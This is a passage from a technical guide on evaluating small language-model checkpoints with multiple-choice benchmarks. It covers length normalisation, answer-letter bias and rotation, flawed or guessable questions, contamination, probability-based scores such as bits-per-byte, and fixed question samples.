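The update improves the score modestly when no correction is applied, but lowers it sharply when scores are corrected per token. The cause of the drop isn't clear, but the newer model is very unlikely to have forgotten so much everyday knowledge, because it scored 85.8% in the lettered format. The length corrections seem to have turned many right answers into wrong ones, as in the example of Earth's core. They didn't do this to the older model, so a correction that suits one model can fail on its successor.

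Someone who has seen the scores under each correction can often choose one that supports the conclusion they prefer. On ARC-Challenge, MPT-7B leads OLMo-7B by 0.8 points when scores are normalized by character count, but OLMo-7B leads by 0.7 points with PMI, so each developer could truthfully report a version in which its own model wins.

Picking the best correction separately for each checkpoint inflates scores, just as keeping the best of several prompt wordings does. If a model were guessing on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge and four corrections gave independent scores, the best of the four would average about 1.3 points above chance. The real effect is smaller because the corrections often choose the same answer, but it is largest when a team most needs to know whether a model has started learning.

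A fixed rule lowers scores very little compared with choosing the best correction for each model, which would have added an average of 0.4 points or less to Gu and colleagues' scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and both parts of ARC.

Besides the final accuracy, the program can store each answer's log-likelihood, its number of characters and, if the team has enough compute for the extra passes, its log-likelihood without the question. Qian and colleagues computed their different scores in this way, from log-likelihoods they had already collected. With these values stored, the team can recompute every checkpoint under another correction in a few minutes if a curve behaves strangely, without running the models again. The main correction should still be the one the team wrote down before the first checkpoint, and any replacement should apply to the whole curve and to every model in the comparison.

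## Answer-position bias, guessable answers and faulty questions

Even if a team keeps its prompts and length correction the same, scores can change for reasons other than learning. The lettered format distorts scores because models tend to prefer some letters to others.

### Models that favour one letter

A model that gives the same letter for every question scores that letter's share of the answer key. In the MMLU test set, A is correct for 3,222 questions, B for 3,462, C for 3,582 and D for 3,776. A checkpoint that always picks A scores 22.9%, and one that always picks D scores 26.9%. If a model switches from always picking A to always picking D between two checkpoints, its score rises by about 4 points, although it has learned nothing about MMLU's 57 subjects.

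The check is to count how often the model picks each letter and compare the counts with the key. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, turns this comparison into one number:

bias index = ½ × sum over the letters of |share of the model's answers − share of the key|

Suppose a model picks A for 10% of the questions, B for 70%, C for 12% and D for 8%, and each letter is the correct answer for 25% of them. The differences are 15, 45, 13 and 17 points, which add up to 90. The index is half of that sum, 45, which is the percentage of the model's answers that would have to change to another letter for it to pick each letter 25% of the time.

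Without solved examples, the 1-billion-parameter model Luciole-1B mostly picked B on this test, and the base version of Gemma-4-E2B mostly picked A. Solved examples cut Gemma-4-E2B's index from 38.3 to 11.2 and Claire-Mistral-7B's from 34.5 to 4.8. They didn't help the models that scored at chance, so a very early checkpoint may strongly prefer one letter even with solved examples in the prompt. *RBCorr* (2026) also found that smaller models usually spread their answers less evenly than larger versions of the same model, and base models less evenly than instruction-tuned ones.

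### Moving the correct answer to another letter

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, measured letter preferences by putting every correct MMLU answer under the same letter. They ran the test four times, once for each letter, without solved examples. These are the accuracies of four base models, in percent:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Average of the four |
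|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 54.5 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| Yi-6B | 61.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 39.1 |

Llama 2 7B ranks last of the four models in the original answer order, but it ranks first when the correct answer is always A and scores below chance when the correct answer is always D. The original key mixes the letters fairly evenly, so most of these gains and losses cancel out, and each model's usual score is within 3 points of its average over the four placements. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found the same on a test of teaching knowledge with a roughly balanced key.

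A balanced key doesn't prevent the preference from costing a model correct answers. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from ARC-Easy. The question is which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. They rotated the options so that each appeared once under each letter, and Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered A every time:

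| Order | Option at A | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | heat | – | – | right |
| Rotated once | electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 | wrong |
| Rotated twice | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 | wrong |
| Rotated three times | light | 0.68 | 0.32 | wrong |

The model seems to have learned something about radiators, because "heat" gets at least a third of the probability in every position, while the other options get almost none unless they are at A. But its bias toward A has a slightly stronger effect than what it has learned.

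Ok and colleagues rotated the options in this way for 41 published models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 12 tests, including both parts of ARC, HellaSwag and a 535-question sample of MMLU. On the tests with at least three options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between a model's best and worst letter for the correct answer. In 15.4% of the pairs of models, which model scored higher depended on the rotation. About half of the models were instruction-tuned, so these results don't directly measure checkpoints early in training. But less accurate models changed their answers far more often when the options moved (a rank correlation of −0.95), so small models are probably affected more.

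A flat histogram doesn't prove that the order is harmless. When every option appears equally often under every letter, Ok and colleagues show that

unevenness of the letter counts = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen answer text changes between rotations. The skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. The unevenness is the flip rate times the skew, because a question on which the model always chooses the same answer text adds one answer to each letter. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 has an unevenness of 0.02, and so does a model with a flip rate of 5% and a skew of 0.4. The first model's answers are much less stable, although the two histograms are equally flat.

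In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the entrance test for US law schools, shuffling the answer options changed small models' results on 25–30% of the questions. About as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Letters in the solved examples

Solved examples can also bias a model towards a letter. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tested 13 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" answer, so the score should be 25%. It gave the models five solved examples and moved the correct answers in the examples and the test question together. No model averaged below 40%, and some scored above 95%, in some cases by openly referring to the answers in the examples. Replacing the letters with dashes and asking for the full answer text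 lowered every model's median score, by 12.5 to 52 points.

These are capable models, and the matching letters gave them a clue that an ordinary test doesn't contain. Normally, the letters in the examples are more likely to add a bias than to give the answers away. Alzahrani and colleagues gave all five examples the same correct letter and tested models on three MMLU subjects with 100 questions each. Llama 2 7B scored 22.0% when every example's answer was A and 34.3% when every answer was D. They also report a much larger fall from the normal score, but that score appears to cover all of MMLU, which is easier than these three subjects. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) ran a similar test on 200 computer science questions from MMLU and found the largest changes in the smaller base models.

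The same study gives an example with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When asked for the capital of France, the model chose C, Paris. When the prompt also included three solved examples about other capitals, it chose B, Madrid. The order of the options also changed between the two prompts, so the examples may not have caused the error, and the first answer could have been correct only because the model happened to pick the right letter.

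Five examples can't be spread evenly over four answer letters, but avoiding an obvious pattern, such as three examples with the answer B, is enough.

### Averaging over rotations

To remove a letter preference, a team can ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, then add up each option's log-probabilities and pick the option with the highest total. If the model adds a fixed amount b(X) to the log-probability of each letter X, every option's total includes the same b(A) + b(B) + b(C) + b(D), so the preference can't affect the choice. In the radiator example, this method picks "heat".

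Using only the original order and its reverse takes less compute. An option at A moves to D and one at B moves to C, so each option's total position bias is either b(A) + b(D) or b(B) + b(C). A preference that falls in equal steps from A to D, such as 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, cancels because both sums are zero. A preference for A alone doesn't cancel. On four-option tests, about half of the models' preference remained on average with this method.

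PriDe, an older method, needs rotations for only a small sample of the questions, 5% in this study. It estimates the model's preference for each letter from the sample and divides it out of the probabilities on the rest. Ok and colleagues compared the methods on tests with at least three options:

| Method | Change in accuracy when the correct answer moves | Pairs of models that change order | Gain in accuracy |
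|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | 0.5 points |
| Original order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | 2.8 points |
| PriDe, then the reverse order | 5.3 points | 10.6% | 2.9 points |

PriDe reduces the bias but doesn't make the ranking of models more stable. Adding the reverse order does, though partly because the model more often gives the same wrong answer in every rotation. The share of questions where this happened rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy.

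Adding the reverse answer order doubles the number of passes through the model in a lettered run, and using four rotations quadruples it. Four rotations of MMLU take 56,168 passes, as many as a full cloze run, which has no letter preference to remove. Cloze is therefore the better choice for a small model that can barely use the letters. Rotations make sense later in training, when the lettered score is above chance and the team wants to use it to compare recipes.

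Moving the options also breaks some questions. "All of the above" makes no sense as option A, and "Both A and B" becomes wrong when the letters change. Alzahrani and colleagues edited three MMLU subjects by hand for this reason. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues found in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) that shuffling lowered the score of every model they tested, and questions like these may explain part of the drop. A team that rotates options should leave such questions in their original order.

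### Answers a model can find without the question

A model can sometimes recognise the right answer from the options alone. A team can check for this by rerunning the test without the questions and measuring how far the score is above chance.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, scored each HellaSwag ending by its average log-probability per token, with and without the passage. The accuracies below are in percent, and the last column is the share of questions on which the model chose the same ending both times.

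| Model | With the passage | Without it | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46 | 37 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 44 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 69 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70 | 52 | 71 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 | 74 |

On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same across all the models and scoring methods tested. All ten models answered 18% of the questions correctly without the passage. Leaked test questions are unlikely to be the main cause, because the models also often repeated their wrong choices, which memorised answers wouldn't explain.

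A more likely cause is the quality of the machine-written false endings. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look for faults in all 10,042 questions and checked a sample of its judgements against human ones. It found grammar mistakes or typos in the false endings of 68.6% of the questions and in 24.1% of the true endings. In 85.1% of the questions, at least one false ending was wildly implausible, such as one that recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats. Some answers can also be guessed from their length. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the true ending was the longest option and 59% when it wasn't, even though the researchers had divided each ending's score by its length.

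They conclude that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense, which seems right, although including the passage adds 9 to 22 points to the scores in the table. They accept that the test may still be useful to engineers. Learning which sentences are plausible is a large part of early training, which helps explain why HellaSwag's curves are so smooth.

Dropping the faulty questions would remove most of the questions based on video captions and leave mainly WikiHow tutorials, so the cleaned test would cover a much narrower range of text. A team can instead keep the full test and plot the model's score when the passage is withheld beside its normal score.

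In the cloze format, this check may need no extra model runs, because a team that has stored the log-likelihoods for PMI normalisation can compute the question-free score from them.

The lettered format needs more care, because a model that isn't shown the question may simply pick one letter more often than the others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal tests, separates this letter preference from clues in the options by placing the correct answer under each letter in turn. If a model picks A half the time, B and C 20% each and D 10%, whatever the options say, its four accuracies are 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, which average 25%. An average clearly above 25% therefore means that the options contain clues. One model, Nova Pro, averaged 27.1% on 400 questions, which was too close to chance to count as evidence of clues. Shuffling the options removes the effect of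 a letter preference but not the clues, because the text of the options stays the same.

Sometimes the prompt contains the answer, as the Technology Innovation Institute found with most of SciQ's questions. Searching each question and its passage for the correct answer finds these cases. The search should also include the wrong options, since a passage that mentions all four reveals less about which one is correct.

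### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and others have two good answers or none. In HellaSwag, Gemini found a better ending than the marked one in 1.1% of questions and more than one correct ending in 8.0%.

Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and published the corrected set as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain some error. The rate varies greatly between subjects and was 57% in virology.

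*Signal and Noise* compared each MMLU subject's error rate with its signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how well the subject separates models. Twenty of the 57 subjects have errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these are also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is only weak evidence of a link, because two sets of 20 subjects chosen at random would share seven on average, and ten or more about one time in 13. Faulty questions probably do make a subject noisier, but a low ratio can have other causes, such as a subject being too hard for any small model.

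A team can find suspect questions by looking for those where its strongest available models all give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. A person then has to check each one, because the models may all be making the same mistake.

### One biased task in an average

An average over many tasks can hide a bias in one of them. *Base model evaluation* (2025), by the Hugging Face user sampathchanda, lists the results of a small model trained with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for building a chatbot cheaply from scratch. The model's average score over 22 tasks is 0.1976. Most of the task scores are between 0 and 0.5, but the score on the yes/no test BoolQ is −0.5218.

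The scores are negative when a model does worse than a baseline. The usual formula for centring a score on its baseline is

centred score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The page doesn't define the baseline, but the score strongly suggests that it is 62%, the accuracy from always answering "yes". If the baseline were 50%, for guessing between two answers, the model's accuracy would be 0.50 − 0.5218 × 0.50 = 23.9%. That is hard to believe, because always answering "no" would get about 38%. With a 62% baseline, the accuracy is 0.62 − 0.5218 × 0.38 = 42.2%, so the model was probably answering "no" to most of the questions. *RBCorr* found that all the models it tested leaned towards "no" on yes/no tests.

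BoolQ lowers the average by 0.5218 / 22 = 0.024. Leaving it out would raise the overall score from 0.198 to 0.232. A perfect score on ARC-Easy, where the model scores 0.535, would add only 0.021 to the average. If the next checkpoint answered "yes" to everything, BoolQ would rise to about 0 and the overall score to 0.221, which would look like solid progress on a plot of the average alone.

A team should therefore check the individual tasks whenever an average changes, and count the model's "yes" and "no" answers on yes/no tasks. It can also compute accuracy on the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and on those whose correct answer is "no", then average the two. A model that always gives the same answer then scores exactly 50%.

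### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a test question with its answer during training may repeat the answer from memory. This is called contamination, and on a score curve it looks just like learning.

The questions in all three benchmarks have been online for years, so they may be in a model's training data. HellaSwag has an additional problem because the true endings of its WikiHow questions come from published articles, which may be in a web corpus, while the false endings were written for the test. Alzahrani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Deng and colleagues hid parts of MMLU questions and asked models to fill them in. GPT-4 restored the missing part exactly in 29% of cases when the prompt included a web address as a hint.

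Alzahrani and colleagues also found that Yi-6B, which ranked third of 11 models on the usual MMLU format with lettered answers, fell to seventh or eighth when they replaced the letters with rare symbols or used the cloze format. They suggest that the model might have overfitted to the style of the benchmark, but they couldn't check because its training data isn't public. The model may also have fallen because it struggled with the unfamiliar formats.

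Teams that train their own models can search their training data for long runs of words shared with a test question, then compare the model's accuracy on the matching questions with its accuracy on the rest. The matching questions may be easier in general, so it helps to make the same comparison for a model trained without the matching documents. Even a small overlap can matter when two recipes have close scores. If a model scores 40% and then memorises the answers to 2% of the questions, its score rises by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points. The cloze format doesn't prevent this, because the model can memorise the text of an answer as easily as its letter.

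### What cancels between two checkpoints

A fault cancels in a comparison only if it changes both scores by the same amount. Wrong answer keys come close, because every checkpoint faces the same wrong keys. Suppose that a share e of four-option questions has the wrong key and that the model would pick the truly correct answer with probability K. On a question with a wrong key, the model is marked right only if it picks that particular wrong option, which happens with a probability of about (1 − K) / 3. So

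measured accuracy = (1 − e) × K + e × (1 − K) / 3

With e = 6%, a model with K = 40% scores 38.8%, and one with K = 50% scores 48.0%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 9.2 points, but the better model still leads. Questions with two good answers add a little randomness, but they are also the same for every model.

Comparing scores doesn't remove the effect of clues in the answer options, because models get better at using them. SmolLM2 leads Pythia 1B by 24 points on HellaSwag, and still leads by 15 when the passage is hidden from both models. More than half of the gap may therefore come from SmolLM2 being better at recognizing plausible endings without the passage. Models also get better at this during a single training run, which explains part of the rise in their HellaSwag scores. More of the effect should cancel when comparing two recipes that produce equally fluent models.

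Letter preferences are the least predictable, and can change between checkpoints and with the training data. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, then gave them a ten-option test with the correct answers spread evenly. Models trained on two-option questions picked A and B too often, while those trained on ten-option questions chose much more evenly. Pretraining differs from reinforcement learning, but web text also contains quizzes, and two corpora may contain different kinds. Using the same prompt for both models doesn't solve this, so the team needs a letter histogram for each checkpoint it compares.

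Contamination cancels out of a comparison between two models only when both have seen the same leaked questions equally often. Two runs with different architectures but the same data come close to this, although a larger model may memorise more. Contamination doesn't cancel between models trained on different corpora, or between an early and a late checkpoint of one run, since the later checkpoint has had more chances to see the questions.

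## Accuracy or a score based on probability

Accuracy counts only the questions on which the model ranks the correct answer first, so it doesn't measure how close the model came on the others. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 at one checkpoint and 0.24 at a later one, but still gives a wrong answer a higher probability. The model has improved, but the question adds nothing to accuracy until the correct answer ranks first, and then it counts in full.

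Averaging over thousands of questions reduces this problem, because at every checkpoint the correct answer becomes the most probable choice on a few of them. But a barely trained model may have few questions where the correct answer is close to becoming the top choice, and near-ties that flip between checkpoints add noise. The testing program has already calculated the probabilities, so a team can also score the model on those.

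### Four scores from the same probabilities

Let P(correct) be the probability of the correct answer after the question, and P(option) the same for any listed option. For one question, the usual scores are

answer probability = P(correct)

relative probability = P(correct) / sum of P(option) over all the options

margin = P(correct) − P(strongest wrong option)

bits-per-byte = −log₂ P(correct) / number of bytes in the correct answer

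The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. Higher is better for the first three, and lower is better for bits-per-byte. Here is the barometer question again, with invented probabilities at two checkpoints of one model:

| Option | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| speed | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| pressure (correct) | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| humidity | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| temperature | 0.30 | 0.28 |
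| Total | 0.50 | 0.60 |

"Pressure" takes 8 bytes, so the scores are:

| Score | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Answer probability | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Relative probability | 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Margin | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.24 − 0.28 = −0.04 |
| Bits-per-byte | 3.32 / 8 = 0.42 | 2.06 / 8 = 0.26 |

All four probability scores improve, while accuracy stays at zero.

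Plain answer probability works badly on tests whose answers vary in length, because short answers dominate the average. If a one-word answer has a probability of 0.04 and a long one has 0.001, improving the short answer by 10% raises the average four times as much as doubling the long one. Teams therefore usually correct for length. Qian and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by the number of characters before converting it back to a probability, which gives 0.10^(1/8) = 0.75 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.24^(1/8) = 0.84 at the later one. On a single English question, this score always ranks checkpoints in the same order as bits-per-byte, because it equals 2 raised to the power of minus bits-per-byte (2^−0.415 = 0.75 at the earlier checkpoint).

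Other studies use similar names for different calculations. As written, the formula in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability itself by the length, which gives 0.10 / 8 = 0.0125 for the same answer. Probability scores from two testing programs are therefore rarely comparable, whereas most readers know what 38% accuracy on MMLU means.

### Where the signal gets lost

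Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation from log-likelihood to accuracy step by step. They scored many sizes and checkpoints from five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute.

On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% for relative probability and was lower still for accuracy. The first drop occurs because relative probability also depends on the wrong options, whose probabilities tend to rise with training too, but by very uneven amounts. This drop isn't due to the coarseness of accuracy, since relative probability is a smooth score.

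A model that gives the correct answer 40% of the probability gets the question right if the three wrong options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. With four options, the model is always right when the correct answer's relative probability is above 0.5 and always wrong when it is below 0.25. In between, it can be right or wrong, depending on how the rest of the probability is split.

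These results show that log-likelihood follows training closely, which isn't surprising, since training raises the probability of text. They don't show that log-likelihood measures a model's knowledge of school science better than accuracy does.

### Evidence for probability scores

Madaan and colleagues compared accuracy with a probability score on their ten 7-billion-parameter models. They divided each score's average across the ten models by its standard deviation and called the result the signal-to-noise ratio. On ARC-Challenge, this ratio was 46 for accuracy and 382 for probability. Unlike the ratio in *Signal and Noise*, it measures only how repeatable a score is.

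The advantage is also smaller than it looks. The probability score appears to be the relative kind, because its averages are close to 0.25 on the four-option tests and close to 0.5 on the two-option ones. On ARC-Challenge it averages 0.268, and a model that knew nothing would get 0.25. Subtracting chance from both kinds of score before dividing gives a fairer comparison:

| Test | Accuracy, as published | Probability, as published | Accuracy, minus chance | Probability, minus chance |
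|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| MMLU, cloze | 303 | 678 | 101 | 50 |
| MMLU, lettered | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Probability keeps its lead only on ARC-Challenge, and ten models give too rough a standard deviation to be sure of that one.

The probability score rose more steadily than accuracy during training on seven of the ten tests that had both scores. But the gains were small on the three benchmarks, with monotonicity going from 0.88 to 0.91 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.95 to 0.96 on cloze MMLU, and staying at 0.99 on HellaSwag. Monotonicity fell on two tests, including GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where it went from 0.74 to 0.30. On lettered MMLU it reached only 0.15, so using a probability score doesn't make a test reliable if the model doesn't yet understand the format.

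*Signal and Noise* provides stronger evidence, because the average score largely cancels out of its ratio and a high baseline can't inflate the result. *Signal and Noise* compares accuracy with bits-per-byte on 1-billion-parameter models trained on the 25 corpora. The last two columns show how often models of 150 million parameters ranked two corpora in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did (decision accuracy):

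| Test | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Pairs in the same order, accuracy | Pairs in the same order, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |

The ratio improves on every test, but the size of the improvement is a poor predictor of the benefit. On ARC-Easy the ratio triples, but the decisions do not change by even one percentage point, probably because they were already good. On HellaSwag the ratio barely changes, but the share of pairs on which the small models agree with the larger ones rises by 21 percentage points.

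The study's formula applies the same score to the small and the larger models, so the bits-per-byte figures in the last column seem to show only that small models' bits-per-byte predicts that of larger models. A team that ultimately cares about accuracy needs to know whether small models' bits-per-byte also predicts larger models' accuracy.

Magnusson and colleagues, who trained the 25-corpus models, compared different scores for the small models while keeping cloze accuracy at 1 billion parameters as the target. At most of the small sizes, answer probability predicted the target at least as well as any other score. On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, probability scores ranked more than 80% of the pairs correctly with 0.01% of the computation of the full run, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens.

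Answer probability lost its advantage as the models grew. Once the trial runs used more than about a tenth of the target's computation, accuracy tended to be the better predictor, and answer probability sometimes even predicted worse than it had before. Relative probability and the margin behaved much like accuracy throughout.

Total probability, the sum of the probabilities of all the options, did about as well as answer probability on the smallest models, although it ignores which option is correct. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text from the test's subject area the model has seen. If so, answer probability probably works for much the same reason at these sizes. That information is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can answer questions.

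### How the advantage changes with model size

Qian and colleagues found the largest gap between accuracy and answer probability. Across their 26 models of 2 billion parameters, answer probability won 93% of its comparisons and accuracy won 6%. Relative probability, which they could test only in Norwegian, came between the two. On the three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer probability won 63% and accuracy 37%.

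The distance-from-chance part of these figures unfairly favours answer probability. Qian and colleagues set the chance level for answer probability at 0, but an untrained model scores well above 0 after the length correction. If a model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a one-token answer of eight letters would get (1/50,000)^(1/8) = 0.26. Measuring from 0 counts that 0.26 as learning.

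The flaw in distance from chance hardly matters for the small models, where answer probability also won 92% of the comparisons on monotonicity and 92% on ranking consistency, but it matters a lot for the larger ones. For those, answer probability won 63% on average but only 44% on monotonicity and 52% on ranking consistency, which implies about 93% on distance from chance. Accuracy and answer probability were therefore about equally good on the two measures without the flaw. The smaller advantage of answer probability in larger models fits with what Magnusson and colleagues found, although "larger" means something quite different in the two studies.

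### Why the competition teams disagreed

In the 2025 competition, three of the winning teams tried probability scores on science questions and came to different conclusions. Team Shaikespear used a length-normalised log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is close to bits-per-byte with the sign reversed. They tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options:

| Score | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance | Overall |
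|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

More than half of the likelihood's overall shortfall comes from scientific compliance. That comparison may be unfair, because compliance measures the size of one model's lead over another, which depends on the units of the score. The likelihood also did worse on signal quality, which doesn't have this problem because it uses only correlations.

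Teams Morai and Noor preferred scores that compare the correct answer with the wrong ones:

Morai's score = log P(correct) − average of log P(wrong option)

Noor's score = log P(correct) − log P(strongest wrong option)

On the barometer question, Noor's score rises from −1.10 to −0.15 and stays below zero until the model chooses the right answer. Morai's score rises from 0.24 to 1.24. It is positive at both checkpoints, even though the model is wrong, because the two weak options, "speed" and "humidity", pull the average down. Morai's score would also rise by 0.77 if the probability of "speed" fell from 0.02 to 0.002, although "speed" was already an unlikely answer.

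The evidence for the two margin scores is weaker than the teams' enthusiasm suggests. Morai's margin score got 0.72 overall on MMLU before the team began removing questions, while Shaikespear got 0.73 with plain accuracy on nearly the same questions. Most of Morai's success therefore came from choosing which questions to keep.

Noor reported that its margin curves were much smoother than its accuracy curves, and *Early-Stage LLM Evaluation*, which describes the same method, says the same. But the team had kept only questions on which the margin rose during training, and this selection partly explains the smoothness.

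In its retrospective, the Technology Innovation Institute concludes that margin scores were consistently better than accuracy at detecting gradual progress. The curves may support this, but the published overall scores don't.

### Fluency, length and better choices

A likelihood can improve when a model gets more fluent without getting better at choosing. Suppose that the barometer model learns that a short noun usually follows "Answer:", and every option's probability rises by half from its value at the earlier checkpoint:

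| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Bits-per-byte | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Relative probability | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Noor's score | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Margin | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Answer probability and bits-per-byte both improve, although the model has learned nothing about barometers. Relative probability and Noor's score don't change, so it is worth looking at one of them as well. The plain margin gets worse, because multiplying a negative gap by 1.5 makes it more negative. This makes it a poor choice for a model that still gets most questions wrong.

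Fluency probably explains part of Shaikespear's result. Both models in the compliance test had seen plenty of ordinary English, so a likelihood that mostly reflects fluency would separate them less than accuracy does. The team concluded that likelihoods can reflect the surface form of the text.

Answer length also affects the score. Shaikespear found that the likelihood curves for short and long questions were clearly separate, even after the length correction. Long answers tend to get a better bits-per-byte, for the same reason that "molten magma" scored better than "iron" after a length correction. This does little harm when a team follows one model on a fixed set of questions, but it can mislead when the team compares different tests, or two recipes, one of which contains more long, formal text.

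A real gain in the probability of correct answers may never raise accuracy, since the probability of a strong wrong option can rise just as fast. The probability score is still useful, though. In the invented example, the relative probability doubled before accuracy changed, and a team would want to know that.

### What to plot

For a small model in the cloze format, the team should plot length-normalised answer probability to see the trend, and accuracy to see how far that trend turns into correct answers. Bits-per-byte shows the trend equally well if its axis is inverted, so that improvement points up on both plots. Relative probability is a useful third curve. The stored log-likelihoods are enough to calculate all of these.

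The relative probability can look flat because length correction brings the options' probabilities closer together. On the barometer question, the corrected value rises only from 0.26 to 0.29, while the uncorrected value rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Madaan and colleagues' models averaged 0.283 on HellaSwag while getting 70% of the questions right. A small rise can therefore be important, and the team should compare it with how much the curve usually moves between checkpoints.

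When the curves disagree, the pattern suggests where to look:

| Answer probability | Relative probability | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Flat | Correct answers are gaining on wrong ones, but few have overtaken them yet |
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The model is getting used to the wording or the subject, with no sign yet of better choices |
| Flat or falls | Rises | Rises | Wrong options are losing probability faster than correct ones, which is real progress |
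| Flat | Flat | Rises | Probably near-ties falling the right way, so wait for the next checkpoints |

The second pattern is the most likely to mislead a team, because the answer-probability curve looks healthy. If the pattern lasts for many checkpoints, reading a few dozen questions with the probabilities of all their options will usually show whether one kind of wrong answer keeps getting the highest probability.

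Choosing between two recipes is harder when the metrics disagree. If recipe A leads on answer probability and recipe B on accuracy, the results of Magnusson and colleagues support choosing A when the trial models are tiny compared with the planned one, and B when they use at least about a tenth of its computation. Their target model had only 1 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the same threshold holds for a 7-billion-parameter model. A sensible compromise is to train both recipes for longer before choosing, and to use relative probability to check whether A's lead reflects more than fluency.

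## Running only a fixed sample of the questions

Testing a model on every question at every checkpoint takes a lot of computation. In the cloze format, each checkpoint requires 56,168 passes through the model for MMLU, 40,168 for HellaSwag and about 14,200 for the two parts of ARC. Over a training run with 50 checkpoints, that adds up to about 5.5 million passes. In *Signal and Noise*, testing 465 models on 30 benchmarks took 94,000 GPU hours, about four times as many as it took to train the study's 20 new 1-billion-parameter models.

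Many teams score each checkpoint on only part of a test. They have to use the same questions for every checkpoint and every model they compare.

### How teams draw their samples

Gu and colleagues draw 1,000 questions from tests with more than 1,500, using a published random seed (1234), so anyone who runs their code gets the same questions. They sample HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. ARC-Challenge has only 1,172 questions, so they run all of them. They make an exception for MMLU and run all 14,042 questions, which then account for about four-fifths of the remaining passes through the model.

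The argument for stopping at 1,000 questions is that prompt wording and similar choices usually change a score more than extra questions would. HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, has the same cap. The argument is good for comparing scores published by different teams. It is weaker for a team following its own training run, because the prompt stays fixed and the limited number of questions becomes one of the main sources of error.

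nanochat's *base eval*, the script that scores base models in Karpathy's project, shuffles each task's questions with the seed 1337 and keeps the first N. By default it keeps them all, and it suggests 100 per task for a quick approximation. The example settings for the project's leaderboard, which Mintlify reproduces, also use every question, but test the model only at the end of training.

If a team shuffles the questions once and takes its sample from the top of the list, it can later enlarge the sample by keeping its old results and running only the extra questions, because the first 100 questions are also among the first 500.

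### How far a sample can be off

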